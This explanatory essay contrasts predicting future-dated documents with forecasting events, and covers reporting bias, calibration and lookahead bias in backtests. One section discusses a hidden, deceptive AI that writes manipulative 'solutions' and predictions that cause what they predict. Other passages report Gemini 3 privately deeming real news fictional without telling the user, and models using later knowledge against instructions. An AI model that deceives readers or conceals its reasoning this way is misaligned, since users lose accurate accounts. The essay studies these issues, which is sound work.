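# Predicting what a document will say about the future versus forecasting the future

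## How does predicting a document differ from forecasting an event?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. Since people write about elections, wars, prices and discoveries, a program that predicts their writing well has to learn a lot about the world, which makes it appealing as a forecaster. But predicting what a newspaper will print about an election is a different task from predicting who will win it, though the two look similar. Both tasks can assign a probability to a candidate, and those probabilities can differ greatly even when the predictor makes no mistakes.

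Here is a concrete case. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the date where the knowledge of the company's current Claude models ends. Suppose someone gives one of these models the first line of a newspaper report from a little over two years later:

> WASHINGTON, Nov. 8, 2028 — Voters on Tuesday elected

A perfect predictor of text would surely write a name next. That could be the likeliest winner, or the name that a novelist or columnist, writing before the vote, would put under that date. The next section discusses whether models treat such a date as real. For now, we can assume the easiest case, in which the text really is a news report from November 2028. Even then, predicting the document differs from forecasting the event because of the way text gets written.

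### What a text predictor learns

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A next-token predictor assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that appear in a passage gives the probability of the passage. During training, the penalty for each token of real text is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to it. This penalty is called the log loss. On average, it is lowest only when the predictor's probabilities match the true ones, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

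Suppose 100 texts share the same beginning, and 70 continue with "won" and 30 with "lost". A predictor that gives "won" a probability of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.61. The penalty would be 0.69 at 50% and 0.76 at 90%. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 70%, the share of texts that continue with "won", regardless of who actually won.

A base model is a model at the end of this training, before its developers train it further to follow instructions or to please human raters. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and a base model conditions on it by assigning a probability to each continuation of a document that begins with that text. It treats even a question as the start of a document, so it may well continue with four multiple-choice options, because many documents list such options after a question.

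The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training text contains nothing, or almost nothing, though in practice it is less exact than a single date suggests. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for the dates where the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI declares a cutoff in mid-2024 and the model, when asked, gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, one in February 2023 and a much steeper one in December 2024. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that the effective cutoff also differs between parts of the same training data, so a model's knowledge of one source can end well before its knowledge of another. A prompt dated a month past the declared cutoff is therefore a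 poor test, and one dated two years past it is safer.

### Two factors

A document prediction is a probability for what a text will say. An event forecast is a probability for what will happen in the world. Basic probability theory connects them:

P(text | date) = Σ P(text | state, date) × P(state | date)

The probability of a text given its date, P(text | date), is the sum of P(state | date) × P(text | state, date) over the possible states of the world on that date. After an election, for example, one candidate may have won, another may have won, or the count may still be going on. P(state | date) is the event forecast, and P(text | state, date), the reporting factor, is the chance that someone writes the text if the world is in that state. A forecaster needs only the event forecast, while a text predictor's output combines it with the reporting factor.

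The probability of an event can differ widely from the probability that a document will report it, because some outcomes are written about more than others. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of collapsing in the next two years, and newspapers write about it in 90% of the cases where it collapses but only 10% of the cases where it survives. In 100 versions of those two years, the bank collapses in 20, which produce 18 articles, and survives in 80, which produce 8. Of the 26 articles, 18, or 69%, report a collapse. A perfect document predictor, given the opening of an article about the bank, would therefore put 69% on collapse, while a perfect forecaster would put 20% on it.

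Every article in this example is true, so the gap comes from the ninefold difference in how often the two outcomes get written up. In odds, the event forecast is 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of about 69%. Someone who knew the 9 could divide by it and get back to 20%, but they couldn't work out the 9 from the 69% alone. An event with a 69% chance and equal coverage of both outcomes would produce the same document prediction, and so would an event with a 50% chance whose occurrence gets 2.25 times as much coverage as its absence.

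Nine is an invented number, but real coverage can be much more skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. A share of mentions isn't quite the same as a reporting factor, since one death can produce a hundred articles and an article can mention a cause without anyone having died. Still, a predictor that estimated death rates from news coverage would be very inaccurate.

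Text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones, which linguists call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes this to ordinary cooperative conversation, in which people leave out what everyone already knows and talk about what is unusual. The bias affects even small facts. For example, language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

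The election prompt causes much less trouble than the bank prompt. Somebody wins, and the papers report the winner whoever it is, so the reporting factor is about the same for each candidate and nearly cancels out. For a genuine report from 2028, the document prediction would therefore be close to the event forecast. But a small change in the prompt's wording can separate the two. Suppose the underdog has a 30% chance, and papers open with the words "In a stunning upset" after 60% of underdog wins and 5% of favourites' wins. If the user adds those words to the prompt, a perfect document predictor moves to 84% for the underdog, even though the user has learned nothing new about the election.

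### Writers who don't know the outcome

Plenty of text about an event comes from people who don't know what happened, and then the reporting factor distorts in another way. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to separate three probabilities that the same words can express. The first is the probability of the event, which is 60%. The second is the probability that a text continues with "heads", which depends on how people write about coins, and models lean towards that word anyway. The third is the probability that a good guesser answers "heads", which should be 100%, because always naming the likelier side is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time.

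If every columnist privately gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, and each writes a column naming the likelier winner, all the columns will name the same candidate. A perfect predictor of those columns would be nearly certain which candidate a column will name, but that certainty shouldn't be read as confidence about the election. Wagner and Abend conclude that the probability of a text naming an outcome matches the probability of the outcome only under demanding conditions. Writers who saw the outcome must report it faithfully, with no tendency to skip dull cases. Writers who didn't see it must hold correct probabilities and name outcomes at random in proportion to them.

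What a document says also depends on what its writer believes. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use a formula similar to the two-factor one. It also averages the probability of a text over worlds, but each "world" is what the author believes to be the case. In their example, a line about swinging swords long ago is likely from a legendary Viking and unlikely from someone reviewing a coffee maker. On this reading, the probabilities of even perfectly sincere text reflect the spread of beliefs among writers. In Wagner and Abend's example, one person in ten says the Earth is flat. An accurate predictor of what people say then gives that answer 10%, which shouldn't be taken as the chance that it's true.

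Wagner and Abend propose having the model state a probability in words or figures, and ignoring the probabilities of its tokens. An honest writer who believes in a 60% chance can write "60%" every time, so guessing well and reporting well no longer conflict. This seems right, but a base model's written figure is also predicted text. If the prompt is a pundit's column that breaks off at "I put the chances at", the model predicts the number such a pundit would print. Wagner and Abend accept that making the number the model's own best estimate takes further training, and that the stated probabilities of current models are often poor.

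A text predictor may still contain an event forecast. To get P(text | date) right across many different texts, it needs something that serves as P(state | date). What people write depends heavily on what is happening around them, which is a decent reason to expect a good model of text to contain a model of the world. The difficulty is separating the forecast from the reporting factor.

### The training data as a camera

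*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. A camera in a vault points at a diamond, and a program learns to predict the camera's images. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, the image is the same as if nothing had happened. Even a perfect prediction of the image therefore doesn't show whether the diamond is still there.

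For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns the world into training text. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into tokens. Anything this process misses leaves no trace in the training text. To predict that text, a model has to capture both the world and the camera. The reporting factor described above represents the camera.

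Hubinger and colleagues call a prompt an observation conditional, because it makes the model's output depend on a certain text having been observed, and never directly on a fact being true. Typing "New York Times" above an article conditions on those words appearing there, not on the newspaper having published the article, since other people can write the same words. Adding a web address and a date would help, but these are further observations that somebody could have faked.

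Researchers tried a small version of this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They first prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model's continuation began with a statement that, regrettably, no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what a paper with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after a research group in the field, the model produced an announcement of a full solution, followed by an outline of it. Each result was a single sample from a model with further training on human feedback, so the results illustrate the point more than they prove it. The second continuation was a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem. The researchers could not tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at solving it.

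What a model infers from an observation depends on its other information. Hubinger's example is a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might continue as if he were going home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might continue as if there had been an earthquake. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as inferring backwards from the text to the hidden state of the world that would best explain it. In the discussion under the online version of their paper, they add that this is a way of thinking about predictors, and that they don't expect to find such a mechanism literally inside a model. The two-factor formula calls for the same caution, because it constrains the probabilities that a perfect predictor would give, however the predictor arrives at them.

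This makes the bank example less paradoxical. If a genuine newspaper article about the bank from two years in the future turned up today, 69% would be the right probability of a collapse, because newspapers seldom write about banks that survive, so the article's existence would be evidence of a collapse. But the user typed the opening line themselves, so its existence isn't evidence about the bank. A perfect document predictor still gives 69%, because it predicts as if the line came from a real article.

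One way to avoid reporting bias, in theory, is to ask for a document that someone would write whatever happened. For example, a yearly register of all banks includes each bank whether it is open or closed, so neither outcome is overrepresented. But for many questions about the future no such register exists, and a model may have seen far fewer registers than news stories.

### Calibration and scores

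To check probabilities against what happened, researchers mostly use three measures.

A predictor is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each made with 70% confidence. If seven come true, the predictor is calibrated at that level, and if only four do, it is overconfident.

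Expected calibration error measures calibration as a single number. It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 60 events, of which 42 happen, and 90% to 40 events, of which 30 happen. The gaps are 0 and 0.15, so the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

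A useless predictor can have a calibration error of 0, just like a perfectly calibrated one. Pavlovic gives the example of a classifier that sees ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" with 70% confidence every time. Its calibration error is 0, even though it can't distinguish the cats from the other pictures. Calibration error also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, so errors from studies with different bins are hard to compare.

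The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that forecasters couldn't play by writing down something other than what they expected. With this one, a forecaster who believes in a 20% chance gets the best average score by saying 20%. It also rewards telling one occasion from another, which calibration error does not. Brier's example has ten forecasts for days of which three were rainy. They score 0.19, while a flat 30% every day would have scored 0.42. (Brier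 counted rain and no rain separately and added them up, so these figures are twice what the modern version gives.)

All three measures need an outcome to compare with, and here the difference between documents and events comes back. Take many events like the bank's collapse, each with a 20% chance and the same lopsided coverage. The stated probability can be 20% or 69%, and the outcome can be what happened or what the articles report:

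| Stated probability | Outcome: what happened | Outcome: what the articles report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Brier 0.16, calibration error 0 | Brier 0.46, calibration error 0.49 |
| 69% | Brier 0.40, calibration error 0.49 | Brier 0.21, calibration error 0 |

Like the Brier score, log loss rewards honest probabilities. A base model's training applies log loss to text, so it pulls the model towards the 69%. A later section reports measurements of how close real models come to calibration. But even a model perfectly calibrated on text would forecast these events worse than a person who answers 50% to everything.

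## What does a language model infer from a future date?

The bank example assumed that the newspaper article really came from two years in the future. A model can't check that, so its output depends first on how it explains a date later than anything in its training text, and then on what it expects to happen to the bank.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways a model could interpret a future date. The model could treat an article dated November 2028 as genuine, on the assumption that its developers collected text for longer than it seemed. It would then have to predict how the world gets from the last events covered by its training data to November 2028, and what a report written then would say. Or it could treat the text as written around the training cutoff and given a later date, as novelists, satirists and columnists do, and as people do when they prompt language models.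 Hubinger and colleagues call this simulating a counterfactual present, an imagined version of today in which someone writes the text in the prompt. A model that does this predicts what a writer of today would put under the date, so its own predictions about 2028 matter only as far as that writer would share them.

### Why a model might assume a present-day writer

Many documents in the training text have dates after the cutoff, such as science fiction, budget projections and documents with typing errors. But people wrote all of them before the cutoff, so training never penalises a model for treating a future date as invented. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a document that contains a full solution to the AI alignment problem. A model might assign a higher probability to somebody having already produced the solution than to a text from the future having ended up in its training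 data.

The model could also infer that its input is a prompt. The internet now holds many examples of prompts and their outputs, and the best explanation for a strange enough text may be that someone is trying to get a prediction out of a model. The model might then continue by writing more of the prompt, which wouldn't help the user. Users would struggle to hide that they are prompting a model, because a real text from the future could contain information that nobody can supply today. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that no one had factored when they wrote. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is much harder.

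They reply that training text comes from many different dates, so the collection could plausibly continue. Developers sometimes train a model on text up to one year and then on newer text, which can leave it with several partial cutoffs, as Pęzik and colleagues found. A model should therefore have some uncertainty about when its data end.

Even slight uncertainty about when the training data ends could make a big difference. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the data, of which 99 stop in 2026 and one continues into 2028. Each version has one speculative piece that opens like the prompt, and the one that continues into 2028 also has 25 genuine articles that open that way. Across all the versions, 25 of the 125 matching texts are genuine, so a perfect predictor would give a 20% chance that the prompt comes from a real 2028 article, even though it gives only a 1% chance that its data runs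 that far. With 400 genuine articles, the chance of a real article would be 80%. But a model that has learned a strict end date for its data would give 0% however many articles there were, so reasoning about ideal predictors alone can't settle the argument.

### What the mixture does to a forecast

Suppose the model gives 80% to "written today as speculation" and 20% to "a real article from 2028". Half of the speculative pieces about the bank have it collapse. Real future articles report a collapse 69% of the time, as before. The model's probability that the text reports a collapse is then

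0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ 0.54

This 54% is neither the chance that the bank collapses, which is 20%, nor the share of real future articles that report a collapse. It doesn't follow either of them closely when they change:

| Case | Chance of collapse | Real articles reporting collapse | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 69% | 54% |
| The bank gets into trouble, and speculative writers don't notice | 40% | 86% | 57% |
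| Speculative writers turn gloomy, and 80% of their pieces have a collapse | 20% | 69% | 78% |
| The model is certain that the article is real | 20% | 69% | 69% |

Doubling the chance of a collapse changes the model's output by three percentage points, while a change of mood among writers changes it by 24. Real columnists read the news, so their speculation would follow events more closely than it does here. Still, most of the output reflects what people like to imagine about banks. Convincing the model that the date is real removes the effect of this speculation but leaves the reporting factor.

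### The evidence from GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their time mostly simulated a counterfactual present, but acknowledged that they had little evidence. GPT-3.5 seemed to write like a person living at the time. Even when explicitly told to predict an authentic future text, it tended to use "today" to mean its own present rather than the date in the prompt.

They also showed excerpts from newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, and asked it whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, which is hard to explain if the model simply treats future dates as a sign of fiction. It also missed much plainer signs of a fake, accepting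 a report of the Democrats' success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms, and a report of snowy weather in New York in July.

An earlier example in the paper used a future date. The researchers replaced it with the "ARC Technical Report" prompt after further tests convinced them that its effect wasn't clearly real.

This is very weak evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of articles or dates, so it's unclear what "often" means. The models had further training to follow instructions, so their answers may not match what a base model would infer. Judging whether an article is authentic is also a different task from continuing it. The results may be impossible to repeat, because text-davinci-002 later gave the researchers different outputs on another prompt, at a setting that should have produced the same text every time. They conclude only that they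 "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, which seems like the right level of confidence.

### Does a date in the prompt change how a model writes?

A model that uses "today" for its own present may be failing to apply the date rather than inferring that the text is fiction. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of this. It measured the year a model treats as the present in two ways. One was to ask the model what year it was. The other was to give it openings such as "In 2030 there" and compare the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the present implied by the model's grammar. In 13 base models, this year was on average only about ten months away from the cutoff.

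The researchers then stated the current year in the prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. Their main test used a small version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which they had trained to expect such a statement. When they asked the model for the year, it gave the stated one 94.6% of the time. Its verb tenses matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied was always between 2019 and 2030. For example, when the prompt put the year at 2058, the model answered 2058, but its tenses implied 2030. Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best of the 12 models compared. It gave the stated year every time and matched it in its tenses 53% of the time.

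Changing the training was only a little more effective. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the text they used for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. When they shifted the years by 200, the model gave the year as 2223 but used verb tenses that implied it was 2022. The tenses seem to come from the huge body of text in the original training, and the stated year from the much smaller body of text in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 gave different years in response to different prompts, and its top choice had a probability of only about 5%. That makes sense for a base model, since it learned from documents written at different times.

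A date can change the year a model names without changing how it writes about time. This could explain GPT-3.5's "today" without assuming that the model believed the text was fiction, but it doesn't rule that belief out. The evidence concerns verb tenses rather than forecasts, and it comes from stating the current year rather than putting a date at the top of a newspaper article.

### Real articles that a model took for fiction

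Many chat models since 2025 write out their reasoning before they answer, so users can see how a model accounts for an unexpected date. In April 2025, a user reported in a Google developer forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, that Google's model described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then wrote that April 3, 2025 was only about a year away.

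*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a blog post about the model's release in November 2025, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had tried the model shortly before its release. It kept responding that the year was not 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles and images from that year, it responded that they were all fake and that he had generated them with AI, and it cited small details as "dead giveaways". Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt, and later noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model gave the correct year.

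The same post quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI and had asked Gemini 3 to edit it. The model's instructions gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model still treated the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario" and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already out, as something it couldn't verify. It then returned its edits without any hint of this.

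Search didn't always help either. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, a user asked who leads the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning had treated the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning included several explanations of the date: a wrong system clock, a test, a fictional setting, a request for predictions, and a future model with future data. This is close to the mixture in the bank example. The model concluded that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were news.

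Some of this may reflect a more general tendency to rely on training data over the prompt. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may go back to what it learned in training when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. The guide advises users to state in such prompts that the text they provide is the only source of truth.

These reports are better evidence than the GPT-3.5 tests in one respect, because the articles were genuine and the model still treated them as invented. So the counterfactual-present reading occurs at least sometimes in a far stronger model. But the reports all concern one family of models, and people post the strange cases rather than the ordinary ones. Blair guesses that Gemini 3 was trained on tests so much that it came to treat everything as a test. If that's right, its behavior is weak evidence of what a base model infers. No controlled experiment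 seems to have given base models the same article under past and future dates and measured whether they continue it as news or as fiction.

### Why alignment researchers wanted the real future

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post, suggested using a language model to simulate a superhuman alignment researcher, to speed up alignment research or perhaps finish it. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompting a model for what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, in 2050. The model would have to work out how the field might develop until then to continue the prompt well. If the model is good enough, its output could include research that nobody has done yet.

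A future date in the prompt only works if the model treats it as real. If the model assumes a present-day author, it predicts what such an author would write, even if it is capable of something better. A text that no one today could write in earnest is most likely a joke. The paper's example is "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could easily be the title of an April Fools' post. A user could add evidence to the prompt that the textbook is serious, such as the page still being up on days other than April 1, detailed reviews by specialists, and signed statements from researchers that the solution works.

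Predicting text from the real future is also dangerous, and the paper discusses two of the dangers at length. One is that an AI may have written the text. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans in 1990, and by a computer in 2022. Similarly, the better the research in a prompt and the later its date, the more likely it is that an AI produced it. If that AI is hostile and deceptive, its "solution" could be a way to manipulate its readers. A model predicting this text would then be imitating a manipulator as accurately as it can, which Hubinger and colleagues argue could be dangerous even if the model is no smarter than a person.

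Sticking to the present doesn't avoid the problem, because a full solution to alignment that appeared today would be so surprising that a hidden AI might be the best explanation for it. One proposed remedy is to use prompts that describe worlds with less AI, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or one where enough alignment researchers survive a nuclear war to carry on working. But if the model assigns some probability to the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and could fake whatever the prompt describes, no such prompt can push its probability of a hostile author below that level. The approach is therefore safest when dangerous AI was already unlikely, which is also when it is least needed.

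The other danger is that a prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted model forecasts the bank's collapse, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it. A model that accounts for its effect on readers might find several forecasts that would each come true if published, and accuracy alone wouldn't favour the harmless one. Training doesn't settle whether a model should account for this effect, because the model's predictions never influenced the text it learned from. Given these dangers, the paper takes no position on whether it would be better for models to predict the real future or a counterfactual present.

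### Would date labels help?

A model may confuse a text set in 2034 with a text written in 2034, but its developers often know when a text was written. In *GPT learning from smarter texts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposes labelling every training text with its source and true date of publication. A story that begins "it was the year 2034" might be labelled 1985. Since the labels would always be right in training, a model should learn to rely on them. A user who wants a textbook on fusion power plants from 2040 could then put that date in the label, and the model would have to predict the science of 2040 instead of a present-day imitation of it.

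The commenter also suggested using labels to query a model's forecasts directly. People could check the probability of the headline "France enters war!" with the label "New York Times, 2040", and see how it changes with other dates. The commenter thought this would only require the model to treat the newspaper as fairly accurate, but the bank example showed that this isn't quite enough. The probability of any exact headline is also tiny, because editors could word the same news in hundreds of ways, so only comparisons between dates would be very informative. Another suggestion was to train the model briefly on the new fusion textbook, labelled as if it had just come out, and then check the headline's probability again. In principle, this would show whether the textbook's release makes a war more likely by the model's estimate, which is the kind of effect that makes published predictions risky.

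Hubinger and colleagues also recommend labels, along with training on texts in order of date. They credit Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds with the idea of putting the labels at random points inside texts. A user could then stop a text anywhere, add the marker that opens a label, and read the date the model fills in. This would be a good way to test what a model infers from a future date. If it fills in 2026 for an article dated 2028, it has inferred that the article is made up. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers should never put a false label in the training data, though users could still put one in a prompt.

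Other commenters were sceptical. One argued that a model that generalises well from its training might infer that anything presented as coming from the future is fiction, since it has never seen a real example. Date labels only partly solve this problem. They teach a model to distinguish when a story is set from when it was published, but no label in training is later than the cutoff, so a label of 2040 is as unfamiliar as a headline from 2040. The model might treat the label as a mistake, or write in the style of the newest texts it has seen. The same commenter doubted that training would produce a detailed model of the distant future at all, because such a model would rarely help predict text from the past.

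Sceptics also objected on practical grounds that models already pick up dates from clues such as the web addresses of news articles, so labels might add little, and that dating most of the web reliably would be very hard. They seem right that labels can't force a model to extrapolate. A model that has learned how writing changed between 2010 and 2025 may or may not carry those changes forward to 2040. Researchers can test this by training models on dated text, as a later section describes.

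## How can a forecast be told apart from a memory?

The obvious way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, though outcomes can take months or years to arrive, and by then newer language models have often replaced the one being tested. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask a model to pretend that it is, say, January 2023, and to forecast events that have since happened. The model has to ignore any training text written after that date, whereas a future-dated prompt requires it to go beyond its training text. Both methods fail if the model doesn't answer as of the given date.

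Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to predict a document using only what was known when the document was written. A model usually trains on texts from many different years, mixed together. When it predicts an article from 2019, anything it learned from articles written in 2021 can lower its log loss, so training rewards it for using later knowledge.

### Lookahead bias

Lookahead bias is an error in testing: the model gets credit for a forecast although its training text contained the outcome. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give it a precise form. They split an outcome into two parts:

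outcome = best possible forecast on the day + surprise

By definition, the surprise in an outcome doesn't correlate with anything available on the day of the forecast. If a model's forecasts do correlate with it, the model must have used later information. For example, suppose someone tossed a fair coin 100 times last year. The best possible forecast was 50% for every toss, so a model that calls 90 of them correctly must have had access to the results.

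For most events, unlike coin tosses, nobody knows how predictable the outcome was. A model that gives 80% to something that happened may have remembered it or reasoned well. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) point out in *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve study, that high accuracy alone is weak evidence of lookahead bias, because people use these models in the hope of accurate forecasts.

### How outcomes leak in

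The most direct way for memory to enter a forecast is through training text that reports the outcome. Stated cutoffs aren't strict, so asking only about later events may not prevent this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Its usual answer was that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions put the cutoff in November, it gave the correct date and place, November 15 in San Francisco. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Developers also collect some of the data for later stages of training after the main cutoff. Such leaks may affect the Oscars experiment in the next section.

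Web search can also leak later information to a model. Many forecasting systems let the model search the web and filter out pages dated after the day the forecast is supposedly made, but website owners edit old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January–September of that year. One result, dated January 14, mentioned the prize. Even unedited pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then.

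El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested Google's date filter on 393 questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer. A model that forecast from pages without such information had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. Its score was 0.10 when the pages stated the answer or strongly hinted at it.

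Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *ForecastGym*, because they had saved search results while their questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 questions with date filters on. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the saved results, 0.137 with filtered results from the same search service, and 0.080 with filtered results from another service. The results from the other service nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions.

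The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the answer is already known in 2035, it must be yes. Someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model given that question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

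### Catching a model with later knowledge

Sarkar and Vafa tested whether a model's predictions included things that nobody could have predicted. They gave Llama 2-70B, a model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019. In these calls, a company's managers discuss its results with investors. The prompt asked for the company's risks in 2020 and told the model to consider only information up to the call, but 6.8% of the answers contained "COVID-19", a term that did not exist yet. For a call by the video company Zoom on September 5, 2019, the model listed both the pandemic and more companies shifting to remote work. The pandemic is clearly a leak, but a good analyst might have predicted the shift to remote work. To find subtler leaks, they repeated the test with calls from 2018. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the risks the model listed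 for 2019 and 8.0% of those for 2020.

Their other test is close to the coin example, because economists commonly treat very close elections as unpredictable. Sarkar and Vafa gave the base version of the same model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives. They asked it who was more likely to win and told it to use only information from before election day. Even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, it named the winner 70–80% of the time. The biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, so any updated after the vote could also have leaked the result. Either way, this accuracy didn't come from forecasting. These tests can detect leakage but can't rule it out, because a model that never writes "COVID-19" may still be using what it has read about 2020.

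Crane and colleagues tested whether later information leaks into a model's recall of economic statistics, which agencies publish and then revise, sometimes for years. A forecaster in 1995 had only the first published figure for the latest quarter. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for past US GDP growth, sometimes as first published and sometimes as finally revised. Its answers mixed the two whichever they asked for. When they asked for the first figure, a mix of about two thirds first figure and one third revised figure best matched its answers for 1980–2019. A model asked to forecast as if it were 1995 would therefore start from figures that partly reflect later revisions.

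They also checked whether the model's recall of one quarter was influenced by data from the next, although the prompt forbade using later data. A simple comparison found no sign of this. Once they accounted for current, past and expected growth, the model's errors correlated with the following quarter's surprise, which they call preliminary evidence of this influence. Telling the model to forecast a quarter without using information about it made its answers only modestly less accurate than letting it use all the information it had.

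The model was also unreliable about when statistics came out. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it for the latest month available in each of 13 data series. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one series named a month whose figures were not out yet. It also often missed figures that were already out. This looks more like a vague memory of dates than deliberate use of later data, and it may also explain why the model's backtested forecasts were good but not implausibly good.

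*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a way to look for leaks in any period, using a future-dated prompt as the control. One of its prompts is dated May 15, 2005, gives the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. A second has the same numbers but is dated February 15, 2030. Both tell the model not to use knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the supplied figures. If the model follows this instruction, the two prompts should produce the same spread of forecasts.

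The two economists, who work at the Bank of Russia, ran this test on three Chinese models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 answers to each prompt. No model passed for interest rates, inflation or growth. The gaps between forecasts under the real and false dates were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. All three models gave lower forecasts from the November 2008 figures under the real date, mostly because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. Under the 2030 date, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often seemed to rest on the supplied figures alone, and only the comparison with 2030 gave reason to doubt that.

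A second test bars models from using information from after the forecast date. All three models failed this too. However, a model may legitimately use the background to 2005, while it has no such background for 2030. This difference, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, could explain a failure. But some answers did use later information. In one dated August 2008, Qwen3 based its inflation forecast on the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

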